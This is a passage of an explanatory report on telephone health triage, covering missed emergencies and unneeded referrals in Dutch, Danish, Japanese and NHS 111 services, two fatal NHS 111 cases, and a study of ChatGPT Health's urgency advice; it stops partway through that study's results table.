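# Automated triage in telephone health advice: missed emergencies, unneeded referrals and whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

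## Telephone triage and its two kinds of error

Telephone triage sorts people who ring a health service by how urgently they need care. Each call ends with a disposition, which is a level of care and a time limit, ranging from "call an ambulance now" to "care for yourself at home". Japan uses five levels: an ambulance at once, a hospital visit within one, six or 24 hours, and no hospital visit (Inokuchi, Jin and colleagues, 2021, *Factors associated with undertriage in patients*). Many countries rely on such lines at night and at weekends, when family doctors are off duty. Doctors answer the calls in some countries and nurses or people without clinical training in others, sometimes with the help of software (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011, *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care*).

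A disposition can be too low, so that a caller having a heart attack is told to wait until morning, or too high, so that a child with a cold is sent to an emergency department. Much of the debate about automated triage, and about the human triage it would assist or replace, concerns how many errors of each kind a service makes and how many it should accept.

### From complaint to disposition

One evening a parent rings an out-of-hours centre in the Netherlands. Their five-year-old boy has just vomited, and they want to know whether to give him the paracetamol they have at home. If the call handler asks for more detail, the parent says that he has vomited three times since about five o'clock and has a slight headache, but is behaving and drinking normally and has no fever, rash or stiff neck. If the call handler also asks about a head injury, the parent remembers that he fell while playing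 that afternoon, cried a lot and has a swelling on the back of his head.

For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling* (2008), Derkx, Rethans and colleagues trained people to pose as callers and present seven scripted cases, three times each, to 17 Dutch centres. None of the centres noticed. In one case, a parent called about a vomiting boy who had fallen. Another case was identical except that the boy had not fallen. A panel of general practitioners (GPs) had agreed beforehand that the first boy should see a doctor the same evening and that the second could stay at home. A separate panel of GPs had agreed on a triage protocol for each complaint, which is a fixed set of questions, normally ordered by urgency, whose answers determine the disposition. The protocol for a vomiting child had fifteen questions, and head injury was fourteenth on the printed list. In the calls about the boy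 who had fallen, the call handlers asked about three of the fifteen on average and gave the right disposition in one call out of 51. They were right in 96% of the calls about the other boy, because they gave much the same advice in both cases.

A clinician in the same room could have felt the back of the boy's head. Over the telephone, a clinician can't examine the patient or measure vital signs such as pulse or blood pressure, and callers mention what they think matters. This parent thought the question was about paracetamol. In *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description*, Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod (2017) studied calls to the out-of-hours service in Denmark's capital region. They traced missed urgency to symptoms described in unusual ways and to how the two people on the line communicated.

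A call handler can also hear the decisive fact and still misjudge the urgency. In another of the Dutch scripts, an adult with a nosebleed had noticed several new bruises, which can point to a dangerous bleeding disorder. One call handler asked about bruising and learned of it, said there might be something wrong with the caller's blood, and advised a visit to the doctor the following week.

### Where software enters the call

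Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, distinguish three kinds of system. Patients use symptom checkers themselves, often with no clinician involved, so the parent would type in the vomiting and read the advice. Clinical decision support is used by the professional. A nurse still talks to the parent while the software prompts questions or suggests an urgency. Nurses on the 1813 helpline in Denmark's capital region have to use such a system, according to Graversen, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*. Automated triage collects the patient's account and generates the urgency or routing itself, and a clinician may or may not review the result. These categories can overlap, since a triage model can be part of a symptom checker or a nurse's decision support.

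All of them can miss a fall that the patient doesn't mention. Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues (2022) point out in *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* that fully digital systems often also lack the patient's medical history and depend entirely on what the user enters.

The usual safeguard is to put a clinician between the model and the caller. A known weakness of this is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it, or to miss what the system failed to flag. A stated reason might help the nurse to check, provided it is faithful, meaning that it gives what actually determined the recommendation. A reason such as "No fever, drinking normally, so home care" for the boy who fell can sound convincing without being faithful. Alamoudi and colleagues argue that explanations in triage should help clinicians trust a system as far as it deserves rather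 than persuade them, and they cite evidence that badly designed explanations increase over-reliance.

People's reasons for triage decisions deserve the same scrutiny. The Dutch callers had instructions to ask why whenever a call handler invited them to the centre. Handlers invited them in 17 of the calls that required it, but in seven of these Derkx and colleagues could identify no clinical reason for the invitation.

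### Counting the errors

Under-triage means giving a less urgent disposition than the caller's condition requires, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. Under-triage by two or more urgency levels is severe under-triage. If the scale shrinks to a single choice, urgent care or not, two proportions describe how a service performs:

Sensitivity = emergencies sent to urgent care / all emergencies

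Specificity = non-emergencies not sent to urgent care / all non-emergencies

Suppose a service takes 100,000 calls, of which 2,000 are emergencies. The table compares three ways of running it, including one that never refers anyone urgently.

| | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 99%, specificity 80% | Refers nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to urgent care | 1,900 | 1,980 | 0 |
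| Missed emergencies | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Unneeded urgent referrals | 9,800 | 19,600 | 0 |
| Non-emergencies kept out of urgent care | 88,200 | 78,400 | 98,000 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.1% | 80.4% | 98.0% |

Overall accuracy ranks the three services in the reverse of the order that someone worried about missed emergencies would choose. The service that refers nobody ranks first because it is right about the 98% of callers who did not need urgent care. Accuracy gives a missed emergency the same weight as an unneeded referral, so when emergencies are rare, it depends mostly on how a service handles the other callers.

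Published under-triage rates use either all emergencies or all calls as the denominator, and a rate per call will nearly always look small. The 100 missed emergencies in the first column are 5% of all emergencies but only 0.1% of all calls.

*Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared advice from a symptom checker called Omaolo with a nurse's in 877 cases. It rated 97.6% of the assessments safe and reported a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 69.2%. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* later put under-triage in the same cases at 17.2% (151 of 877). That is higher than the 2.4% not rated safe because the 2.4% covers only the 21 assessments that reviewers thought critical enough to examine one by one. They found no compromised safety in those.

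### How likely an emergency must be

Which of the first two columns is better depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Write p for the probability that a particular caller has an emergency, C_under for the cost of missing it and C_over for the cost of an unneeded urgent referral, and let correct decisions cost nothing extra. An urgent referral turns out to be unneeded with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Withholding the referral has an expected cost of p × C_under. Referral is the cheaper choice whenever p × C_under is larger than (1 − p) × C_over, which happens when p is above the threshold

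p* = C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless referral, p* is 1/51, or about 2%. The service should then send a caller to urgent care even when the odds are 50 to 1 that nothing serious is wrong.

The same result can be applied to the table. Suppose that the second column shows the same system as the first with a lower threshold, so that it refers everyone the first does and 9,880 more people. Eighty of those extra people, or 0.8%, have emergencies, which is below the 2% line. At a ratio of 50, the first column is therefore better, because its errors are as bad as 14,800 needless referrals, compared with 20,600 for the second. The more cautious setting is better only when a miss is more than 122.5 times as bad as a needless referral (9,800 extra needless referrals divided by 80 extra emergencies caught). Anyone who prefers it on grounds of safety has accepted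 a ratio of at least that size.

The formula's probabilities have to be accurate, so that about two in every hundred callers rated at 2% have an emergency. Using a single C_under also gives a missed stroke the same weight as a missed broken wrist. C_over varies with who bears the burden of an unneeded referral and when.

A missed emergency mainly harms the caller, who gets treatment late and may get worse in the meantime. An unneeded referral can also harm the caller, through the investigations and treatments that Nguyen and colleagues mention. But much of the harm falls on other people, such as patients further back in the emergency department's queue. Huibers and colleagues note that over-triage can endanger patients if it overloads a service and delays treatment. One more unneeded referral does little harm when the department is quiet but considerably more when it is full, so a referral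 threshold that suits quiet periods may be too low for busy ones.

Services rarely write such a ratio down, but their staff still apply one, and it varies from person to person. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* estimated the point at which each nurse moved from a low urgency code to a higher one, and found that it correlated with the nurse's triage decisions over a year. In England, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* found that the odds of potential under-triage varied even more between individual clinicians than between services.

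Accuracy also varies by complaint. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage* measured Dutch out-of-hours triage against life-threatening events and found a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.34 for chest discomfort, compared with 0.63 and 0.61 for shortness of breath. Call handlers setting a lower threshold for chest complaints could explain this pattern, though breathlessness may just be harder to judge by ear. *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage* tested two short scoring rules on callers with chest pain and found a similar trade-off. Both rules had higher specificity than the existing Dutch protocol but missed more cases. The study favoured the protocol because missing an urgent case carries the greater clinical risk.

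Nguyen and colleagues report that the American College of Surgeons considers 5% under-triage and 25% to 35% over-triage acceptable for injured patients. No such standard covers all patients.

### How well people do it

Any claim that a model triages safely should be compared with how safely people triage. The most quoted figures for this come from the review by Huibers and colleagues, which covered studies published between 1989 and 2009 and gives average rates of safe triage for three groups. Among unselected real callers, 97% of contacts were safe (ten studies, 4,934 contacts). Among real patients with highly urgent problems, 89% were safe (five studies, 1,266 contacts). In ten studies where simulated patients presented high-risk problems, the average was 46%, and individual studies ranged from 9% to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues, some of whom worked for the digital health companies Your.MD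 and eConsult, repeat the 46% as a result for high-risk groups without mentioning that the patients were simulated.

In this review, "safe" means free of under-triage. Over-triage counts as safe, so a line that sent an ambulance to every caller would score 100%. The 97% is also less reassuring than it looks because, as in the table, a service that never referred anyone would score 98% if 2% of calls were emergencies.

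The gap between 89% and 46% is harder to interpret. Huibers and colleagues suggest that the way decisions are judged affects both figures. Researchers write simulated cases with one right answer, fixed in advance, so any other answer counts as an error. With real calls, experts usually judge the decision afterwards, when many problems that seemed urgent have turned out to be less so, and hindsight makes a relaxed decision look sound. The 89% average also includes one study that found 70% of its contacts unsafe, and without that study it rises to 93%. It seems reasonable to treat 89% as somewhat too high and 46% as a result for cases designed to expose mistakes.

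Better evidence on ordinary calls comes from Denmark, where two ways of organising the work exist side by side. Graversen and colleagues randomly selected 1,294 recorded calls answered by GPs without decision support, nurses with it, or hospital-type physicians of various specialities. One of 24 experienced physicians listened to each call, with beeps masking the caller's identity and the triager's profession, and rated the disposition on a seven-point scale. Under-triage was clinically relevant in 7.3% of the GPs' calls, 3.7% of the nurses' and 6.1% of the hospital-type physicians'. GPs over-triaged least often, at 4.3%, compared with 9.1% for nurses and 8.2% for hospital-type physicians. Nurses spent nearly five minutes on each call and GPs about three.

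The nurses missed cases about half as often as the GPs and over-referred about twice as often, which is consistent with a lower threshold for referral. They also did better on several parts of the conversation, including asking the essential questions, so skill may explain some of their advantage. Graversen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of training and organisation, which also differed between the groups.

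In *Factors associated with undertriage and overtriage in telephone triage*, Graversen, Pedersen and colleagues also studied 405 calls from people aged 30 or over with abdominal pain, which can have causes ranging from indigestion to a tearing aorta. Clinically relevant under-triage occurred in 7.9% of these calls, compared with 44 of 806 (5.5%) in the random sample, and nurses again under-triaged about half as often as GPs. The rate for abdominal pain was 13.2% at night and 6.4% during the day and evening. This difference may be due to tired staff or to stricter triage when fewer appointments are available. The assessors also knew the time of each call and may have judged night-time decisions by a different standard.

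The Dutch study with simulated patients gives a much darker picture. Derkx and colleagues report that call handlers chose the right urgency in 58% of 357 calls, set it too low in 41% and too high in 1%. Even the 58% flatters them. Four of the seven scripts called for self-care, so a recorded message telling everybody to stay at home would have scored 57%. Of the 153 calls in which the patient needed to be seen that evening, 17 ended with that advice, a sensitivity of 11%. (The paper's counts do not quite reconcile: 136 missed calls would be 38% of the total, not 41%.)

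None of the scripts required immediate care, so the 11% figure does not show how often Dutch centres miss emergencies such as heart attacks. The researchers cite earlier work in which triagers handled highly urgent calls accurately but made mistakes on moderately urgent ones. In three of the scripts, only one answer revealed the need for care, so they tested how thoroughly triagers asked questions more than whether they recognised an obvious emergency. However, asking more questions did not reliably improve decisions. One centre asked 42% of the obligatory questions, twice the average, but chose the right disposition in only 52% of its calls.

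### What a disposition is judged against

The gap between 3.7% and 41% is partly due to differences in the callers and partly due to differences in the reference standard. A disposition may be judged against an expert panel's opinion, a protocol's answer or what later happened to the patient.

The measured rate of under-triage depends on the cut-off, even when the same experts assess the same recordings. The Danish scale has three grades of under-triage, and the mildest covers calls that could have been triaged "somewhat higher". Graversen and colleagues left that grade out of their clinically relevant figures. Including it raises under-triage from 3.7% to 10.3% for nurses and from 7.3% to 17.8% for GPs. The rate also depends on who assesses the calls. Assessors rated calls more favourably when the call handler shared their professional background, and the panel included no nurses. Adjusting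 for this generally moved the comparison further in the nurses' favour.

Judging triage by what happened to the patient avoids relying on the panel's opinion, but it has other problems. Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*, reviewed 14 studies for Ireland's Health Research Board and rated the evidence on every outcome as of very low certainty. One of those studies counted a call as under-triaged if the caller later went to an emergency department unreferred and needed more care than their disposition had allowed for. For the same calls, the under-triage rate was 8.7% after one day, 10.6% after three and 13.1% after seven. A longer follow-up period includes illness that was slow to become apparent, but also illness that began after the call.

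Using the final diagnosis gives a stricter definition of an emergency. By that standard, Burns and colleagues report a sensitivity of 73.5% for strokes and transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply) and 78.5% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The first figure means that about a quarter of strokes and transient ischaemic attacks were missed. That is a share of the patients who had those conditions, whereas the Danish nurses' 3.7% is a share of all calls, so the same service could produce both figures.

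Conversely, a good outcome can hide an error. Someone who receives the wrong advice may feel uneasy, ring again and get treatment in time, and Huibers and colleagues suggest that many do. A standard based on harm would not count this as an error.

The protocol's answer is the most convenient standard for judging software, because it exists for every call and nobody has to trace the patient. But a model that matched the protocol on every call would get a perfect score and still miss every patient the protocol misses. *Rationale and design of a cohort study evaluating triage*, the plan for a Dutch study of callers with chest pain, notes that the national triage system rests on expert opinion and proposes to test it against what happened to the patients.

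## Deaths, missed urgency and unneeded referrals in England's NHS 111

People in England ring NHS 111 when they need urgent medical advice but do not think they need an ambulance. The service triages more than 50,000 calls a day. A call handler with no clinical training reads out questions from NHS Pathways, the health service's triage software, enters the answers and passes on the software's recommendation. According to *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, about 24% of calls go straight to emergency care, 15% end with advice on self-care and 8% go to a general practice, dentist or pharmacy. About half go to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically rings the caller back and triages them again.

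This two-step arrangement, which is unusual internationally, is meant to save clinicians' time. For *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage* (2025), Sexton, Dale and colleagues interviewed 18 patients and carers in England and seven in Northern Ireland, where a clinician does the triage from the start. The English callers complained about waiting for a second call and having to repeat everything. One man said the first step was like "talking to a computer basically". But the call handler still has to decide whether the caller's answer counts as "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the disposition depends on that choice.

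### William Mead, 2014

William Mead, a twelve-month-old who lived in Cornwall, died of blood poisoning on 14 December 2014. He had pneumonia and an abscess in his left lung. A GP had seen him two days earlier with a temperature of 40°C and sent him home. His mother rang 111 at about four o'clock the next afternoon, a Saturday. The call handler chose the questions for vomiting, and after 14 minutes the software recommended contact with a health professional within six hours. NHS England's *Root Cause Analysis Investigation Report* (2016) goes through the call question by question.

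| Subject of the question | What William's mother said | What the call handler did |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting for every breath | No, but his breathing was slightly more laboured, and he had been coughing for two to three weeks | Did not ask enough about either |
| Limp or floppy | Not floppy, but limp: if you picked up his arm, it flopped down | Did not ask more |
| Crying for more than an hour | He had cried for 45 minutes and was now calmer, but was staring into space | Chose "No" |
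| Abdominal pain | Nothing that amounted to a "yes" | Chose "No", which led to the six-hour limit |
| Fever for three days or more | He had had a temperature for a day and a half, and it was now lower than expected | Had no question to ask about a falling temperature |

The answer about abdominal pain determined the time limit. A "yes" would have reduced it to two hours, while "not sure" would have had the same effect as "no". Earlier in the call, the handler had typed that William was in severe pain, although his mother never said so. The handler did not go back to that note when the question about pain came up. The reviewers accepted "no" as a fair record of her answer, although they thought crying in a child of this age might have justified a "yes".

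The reviewers considered the fall in temperature the most telling sign, because it can mean that a child with sepsis (a runaway reaction to infection) is deteriorating fast. NHS Pathways could not register it, since its questions were about fever that lasted or came back. Several other answers fell just short of a cut-off. William's breathing was laboured but he was not fighting for breath, and he had cried for 45 minutes rather than an hour. The combination might have worried a clinician. The reviewers thought that so many unrelated details should have led the handler to treat the call as complex and bring in a clinician.

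In the Dutch test calls, handlers usually failed to ask about the relevant fall. William's mother volunteered much of the important information, but this did not affect the outcome.

NHS England's reviewers found no serious failings in the call handler's decisions, but they criticised the handler for not probing enough and the software for its limited sensitivity to signs of sepsis. The first criticism is a little harsh, because handlers were trained not to deviate from the script, though they were also taught to probe. The reviewers were more critical of the GPs. They concluded that the GP who saw William on the Friday should have sent him to hospital, and that earlier appointments had offered chances to treat or investigate the infection. They did not blame his recent vaccinations, and they considered the GP's failure to record his temperature immaterial. They wrote that William would probably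 have survived if any of the missed opportunities had been taken.

An out-of-hours GP rang at 6.52 pm, when William was in bed and seemed peaceful, and advised leaving him to sleep. The GP could not see William's medical records. He began by checking his understanding that William had been vomiting and in severe pain, so the handler's mistaken note seems to have reached him. He was not told about the crying, which is audible throughout the recording of the first call. The reviewers thought that most GPs would have reached the same view from the symptoms described over the telephone.

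The report concludes that with a two-hour limit the GP would have heard William crying and probably recognised a child in distress. Elsewhere it says this "can only be surmised", which seems the safer wording. The GP rang a little over two and a half hours after the first call ended, so a two-hour limit might have brought his call forward by only about 40 minutes.

NHS England's *Response to the Recommendations in the William Mead Root Cause Analysis* (2016) lists changes to the software, including a new question about whether a baby or toddler is severely ill with cold hands and feet. For children under one whose parents describe them as cool, cold or clammy, the least urgent outcome became an emergency department within an hour, even if they had no other symptoms. This rule would not have covered William, who had turned one 16 days before the call. For children aged one to five, NHS England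 expanded the guidance on a question about confusion, and a "yes" would now lead to primary care within two hours at the latest. That might have picked up William's staring. NHS England also planned to send more complex calls to clinicians.

Changes like these lower the threshold for urgent care, so they also send in more children who turn out to be well, though the response doesn't estimate how many. Concern about how the software handles very young children continued after the changes. After a newborn died from sepsis, another coroner wrote that the 111 algorithm was "not effective in assessing the deteriorating newborn", according to InquestIQ's *Oscar Keenan*, an online copy of the coroner's report. A GP had rung back within the hour and sent the family straight to hospital, but the baby died the same day.

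### Hannah Royle, 2020

Hannah Royle was 16, autistic and unable to speak. On 20 June 2020, after she began vomiting, her father rang 111 rather than 999 because he did not want to add pressure on the emergency service during the pandemic. He was told to expect a call from a primary care doctor within 12 hours. Her mother rang at about six o'clock to say that Hannah was worse. Hannah was still retching, could not keep fluids down and had an abdomen "tight as a drum". Her mother suspected a blockage.

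The call handler went through the questions for abdominal pain and recorded three answers of "not sure". He then consulted a clinical adviser, who told him to ask more questions. He did so, then asked Hannah's mother to take her to an emergency department. Hannah's heart stopped on the way. Her stomach had twisted. Surgeons corrected the twist, but she had suffered irreversible brain damage and died on 1 July.

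In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* (2021), the coroner, Henderson, traces the error to several failings. She found that both calls were "significantly non-compliant" because the handlers had not completed the algorithm correctly, allowed for Hannah's disabilities or passed a complex case to someone more senior. She called the clinical adviser's skill and expertise "wholly inadequate" for the role because the adviser had no relevant experience as an emergency department nurse. She also criticised the software, whose questions on abdominal pain did not distinguish well enough between its many possible causes, and the service, which made no allowance for disability when handlers completed the algorithm. She concluded that Hannah died from natural causes, contributed to by neglect.

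Questions about pain rely on the patient being able to say where it hurts and how badly. Hannah could not, so "not sure" may have been the most accurate answer her mother could give. The software's uncertain result led the handler to seek a clinician's opinion, as intended in a two-step system, but the clinician did not recognise the emergency either.

The second call's disposition was an emergency department, only one level below an ambulance on most scales. The difference mattered because Hannah's heart stopped in her parents' car. The coroner found an avoidable delay in resuscitating her, which either an ambulance or earlier admission could have prevented. Her parents told the inquest that they would have rung 999 if they had known that 111 call handlers needed no healthcare qualification.

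The two investigations treat the call handlers very differently, partly because William's handler mostly kept to the script and Hannah's did not. The difference may also reflect each investigation's purpose, since NHS England's terms of reference were to find improvements "rather than to apportion blame". Both investigations started from a death, so they can show how an urgent sign was missed but not how often this happens.

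### Unusual descriptions and difficult conversations

The Danish researchers Gamst-Jensen and colleagues linked under-triage to symptoms that do not match the textbook, as in an answer like "not floppy, but limp". They looked for people who rang the medical helpline in the Copenhagen area without being offered a visit, an appointment or admission, then rang for an ambulance within two hours and ended up in hospital. After exclusions, 327 calls met this definition. Of these, 24% involved digestive conditions, 19% circulatory conditions and 15% respiratory conditions.

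The researchers listened to 31 calls about 19 of these patients. In one, an elderly woman whose breathing was audibly affected compared her severe abdominal pain to the kidney stones she had once had. The call handler settled too early on a harmless explanation, telling her it was "probably just a stomach infection" and that she should take two paracetamol and rest. She later rang for an ambulance, and the ambulance service triaged her as having chest pain. Another patient, a man with a gallstone, played down his severe pain and suggested that he might be constipated or have eaten too much.

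Some call handlers were dismissive. One told a caller that they would not be believed if they rang back in ten minutes to report a temperature of 40°C. But rudeness and poor technique cannot explain all the errors, because 21 of the 31 calls scored acceptably on a scale of communication skills. The researchers listened only to calls that had gone wrong, so odd descriptions and awkward conversations may be just as common in calls that go well.

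Callers can also misunderstand the words call handlers use. HSJ's *Another coroner warns of future deaths if action is not taken* reports the inquest into the death of Alexander Davidson, a 17-year-old who rang 111 with abdominal pain, vomiting and diarrhoea in January 2018 and died of sepsis the following month. He had "struggled to comprehend" the medical terms call handlers used. If a caller does not understand a question, the software will still process the answer as if the caller had understood it.

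Under-triage is also linked to the patient's age and medical history. Inokuchi and colleagues studied a Japanese service that sends doctors to the homes of patients whom nurses have triaged as needing a hospital within one or six hours. They counted patients as under-triaged if the visiting doctor decided they needed an ambulance. Among patients who needed more than over-the-counter medicine, 83 of 495 aged 75 or over (17%) and 48 of 5,008 children up to 15 (1%) were under-triaged. After adjustment for age and other conditions, the odds of under-triage were about twice as high for people with diabetes, dementia or a previous stroke.

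Inokuchi and colleagues suggest that people with dementia or a previous stroke, and their carers, may struggle to describe the symptoms. The protocol took diabetes into account but had no separate category for people over 75 or for a previous stroke. But only ten of the under-triaged patients had dementia and 13 had had a stroke. The visiting doctors may also have been quicker to call an ambulance for a frail patient, and nobody checked whether hospital staff agreed. In the English study of calls triaged twice, older people did not have higher odds of potential under-triage.

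*A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors* (Poots, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) covers 96 studies of what makes telephone triage more or less safe. Of these, 47 dealt with the caller, 39 with the call handler, 35 with tools and technology, 30 with organisational conditions such as staffing, and only six with the physical environment, such as noise. These counts reflect what researchers have studied, which may not be where most errors arise. Very few of the studies used data from real incidents, and only two focused on call handlers without clinical training, who take the first call in most of the UK. Poots and colleagues, who worked with a provider of NHS 111 services, say that many healthcare systems routinely review incidents but the results often stay inside the organisation.

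### The same calls triaged twice

The best data on NHS 111's two steps come from *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, which covers 98,946 calls to three urgent care providers in north-west England between April 2019 and October 2020. Each call had a disposition from a call handler using NHS Pathways and another from one of 253 clinicians using different software, Odyssey. The researchers linked the calls to hospital records and found that 20,745 patients (21%) attended an emergency department, were admitted to hospital or both in the following 24 hours. Of those who attended an emergency department, 68% went home without being admitted.

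| | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Calls given a limit of two hours or less | 70,428 (71%) | 19,984 (20%) |
| Share of those who attended an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Share of those admitted to hospital | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Sensitivity for emergency attendance, limit of six hours or less | 93.5% | 80.4% |
| Sensitivity for admission, limit of six hours or less | 94.1% | 81.5% |
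| Specificity for emergency attendance, limit of one hour or less | 65.4% | 97.7% |

The first step was more sensitive largely because it rated so many calls as urgent. The researchers call this step risk averse, which suits a service whose call handlers cannot use clinical judgement and can pass on doubtful cases.

Based on the study's counts, call handlers gave a limit of two hours or less to about 78% of the people who went on to attend an emergency department and 70% of those who did not. For clinicians the figures were 49% and 13%. The clinicians applied a higher threshold and also separated the two groups much better than the call handlers, who barely separated them.

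Part of that advantage, however, may have arisen because callers heard the clinician's advice last and followed it. If a clinician told a caller to go to an emergency department and the caller went, that counted as a correct prediction. Clinicians also used different software, so the study cannot separate their skill from the effect of Odyssey's questions. One of the researchers, Jeremy Dale, is a director at OneAdvanced, which supplies Odyssey, as Sexton and colleagues disclose in their interview study.

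Ratings made on arrival at the emergency department are a useful check because they depend less on who told the patient to go. Staff there rated 3,003 patients as needing immediate or very urgent care. Call handlers had set a limit of one hour or less for 52.5% of them, and clinicians then did so for 23.2%. The clinicians under-triaged 493 of these patients (16.4%), meaning they assigned them to something less urgent than care within six hours. The study's table implies that call handlers had under-triaged 159 (5.3%). The clinicians' assessment made triage more efficient, but it also lowered the urgency for some people who turned out to be very ill.

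Between the first step and the second, the number of calls with a limit of two hours or less fell by 50,444. After allowing for upgrades, 2,911 of those callers were admitted to hospital within a day, or about one for every 16 who were not. If admission is the test of need, the clinicians' stricter standard is better only if delaying care for one admitted patient is less than about 16 times as bad as an unneeded urgent response. The balance may favour the clinicians more than this suggests, because many patients who need a hospital bed can safely wait more than two hours for it, and 59% of those admitted went home within a day.

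#### What the 1.7% measures

The study's main safety finding was potential under-triage in 1,725 calls, or 1.7%. In these calls, the clinician advised something less urgent than care within six hours, but emergency staff rated the patient as immediate or very urgent (493 patients) or the patient was admitted to hospital within 24 hours. Some patients were in both groups.

Like other rates per call, the 1.7% looks small because most callers were not seriously ill. Among people who were admitted, potential under-triage was 18.6%.

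The word "potential" is fair, because 63% of the under-triaged patients who were admitted were out of hospital within a day, and a few of the admissions were planned. Others may have got worse after the call and followed the clinician's advice about what to do if they did. But the definition also misses some errors. It would not count a child who died at home without reaching hospital, so it would probably have missed William Mead's death. Hannah Royle's second call would have counted as correct, because it ended with a referral to an emergency department.

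The study also leaves out callers who were referred directly to an ambulance or told to look after themselves at the first step, so its figures for call handlers do not cover the whole service. It cites earlier work by Lewis and colleagues, which found that 11% of people whom 111 had advised to care for themselves attended an emergency department within 48 hours. Staff there judged that 88% of those who attended had urgent needs.

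The risk of under-triage varied more with who answered the call than with who made it. The odds of an under-triaged admission were 5.6 times as high at one provider as at another, after adjustment for symptoms, age and time of call. Among the middle 95% of clinicians, the highest odds were 16 times the lowest. The odds were also 1.7 times as high between midnight and 6 am as in the afternoon, and about 1.7 times as high in calls of under five minutes as in calls of ten to 15 minutes. Clinicians in a hurry may skip some of the software's questions, but some calls may also be short because the problem sounded simple.

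### The costs of unneeded referrals

An emergency visit that ends with the patient going home may still have been needed, for instance to rule out a heart attack. The urgency rating given on arrival is a better guide to whether the visit was needed. Among attenders with a rating, 38% were rated "standard" or "non-urgent". The health service regards "standard" cases as suitable for an urgent care centre or minor injuries unit. Triage did not cause all of these visits, since clinicians had given only 43% of these patients a time limit of two hours or less. The rest may have gone because someone who saw them later advised it, because they got worse, or because they preferred to go.

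The first step distinguishes poorly between more and less urgent patients. Call handlers had given 45% of these less urgent patients a time limit of one hour or less, compared with 52.5% of the most urgent. The researchers expect that using the first step alone would create significant avoidable work for emergency departments, urgent care providers and ambulance services, and they advise against it.

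That extra work can harm other patients. Inokuchi and colleagues say many countries set up out-of-hours services because of delays in crowded emergency departments, and they cite research linking crowding to heart complications in patients with chest pain. We can't infer from this link how many complications are due to telephone triage. A crowded system can also put off people who need it. Hannah's father chose 111 because he worried about burdening 999, although the pressure then came from the pandemic rather than from over-triage.

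There is less evidence about ambulances. Lewis and colleagues found that fewer than 70% of the people whom 111 referred to the ambulance service or advised to go to an emergency department went to one. Some of the others may have received useful treatment from an ambulance crew at home. If a crew had nothing to do, the visit still kept it from answering other calls.

The same figure could mean that callers stop trusting advice that is often too cautious, or equally that they felt better. Sexton and colleagues found plenty of frustration with scripted questions but did not measure whether it made people ignore the advice. Their interviews do suggest that trust can prevent unneeded visits, since callers have to believe self-care advice before they will follow it. One woman stayed at home after a nurse went through her concerns thoroughly and told her what to watch for, and she thought she might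 otherwise have gone to hospital.

### Scripted software and AI

These investigations describe NHS Pathways as a script in which people write the questions and decide where each answer leads. That is why NHS England could respond to William Mead's death by adding a question and changing a minimum disposition. The evidence from 111 is therefore about scripted software and the people who use it. It does not show whether any national advice line was using or testing AI triage by late 2026, or how a model trained on past calls would have handled William's or Hannah's.

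NHS 111 also has an online version, which has no call handler at the first step. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Chloe Ellis* (2025), a coroner describes a patient who had completed an online assessment before going to Dewsbury District Hospital. It recorded her use of oral contraceptives and a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, but the hospital's clinicians could not see the assessment. The coroner thought access to these assessments might protect patients when an emergency department takes an inadequate history.

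## The test of ChatGPT Health's urgency advice and the dispute over its result

People who ask a chatbot for health advice, like those who fill in an online assessment, get it without speaking to anyone. On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that answers health questions and can suggest how soon to see a clinician. Two days later, researchers led by a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing that advice. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot had under-triaged 52% of emergencies. Other researchers soon questioned how much of this figure was due to the chatbot rather than the design of the test.

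### The cases and the scores

The researchers wrote 30 patient cases and turned each into two vignettes, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added results such as vital signs and blood tests. They wrote 16 versions of each vignette, varying the patient's race and gender. In half, a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and in half, a problem such as a lack of insurance or transport made it harder to get care. They sent each of the resulting 960 messages in a new conversation.

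Every message included instructions to give an explanation of up to 150 words, a confidence score and one of four letters. A meant staying at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and D going to the emergency department now. The instructions also limited the chatbot to the information provided and required it to pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

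Three doctors set the reference standard, using guidelines from medical societies. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls them independent. They judged the cases separately and agreed closely, but all three were among the study's authors. They settled on one correct letter for 30 vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring letters for the other 30. The headline figures come from the first group.

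| Correct answer | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

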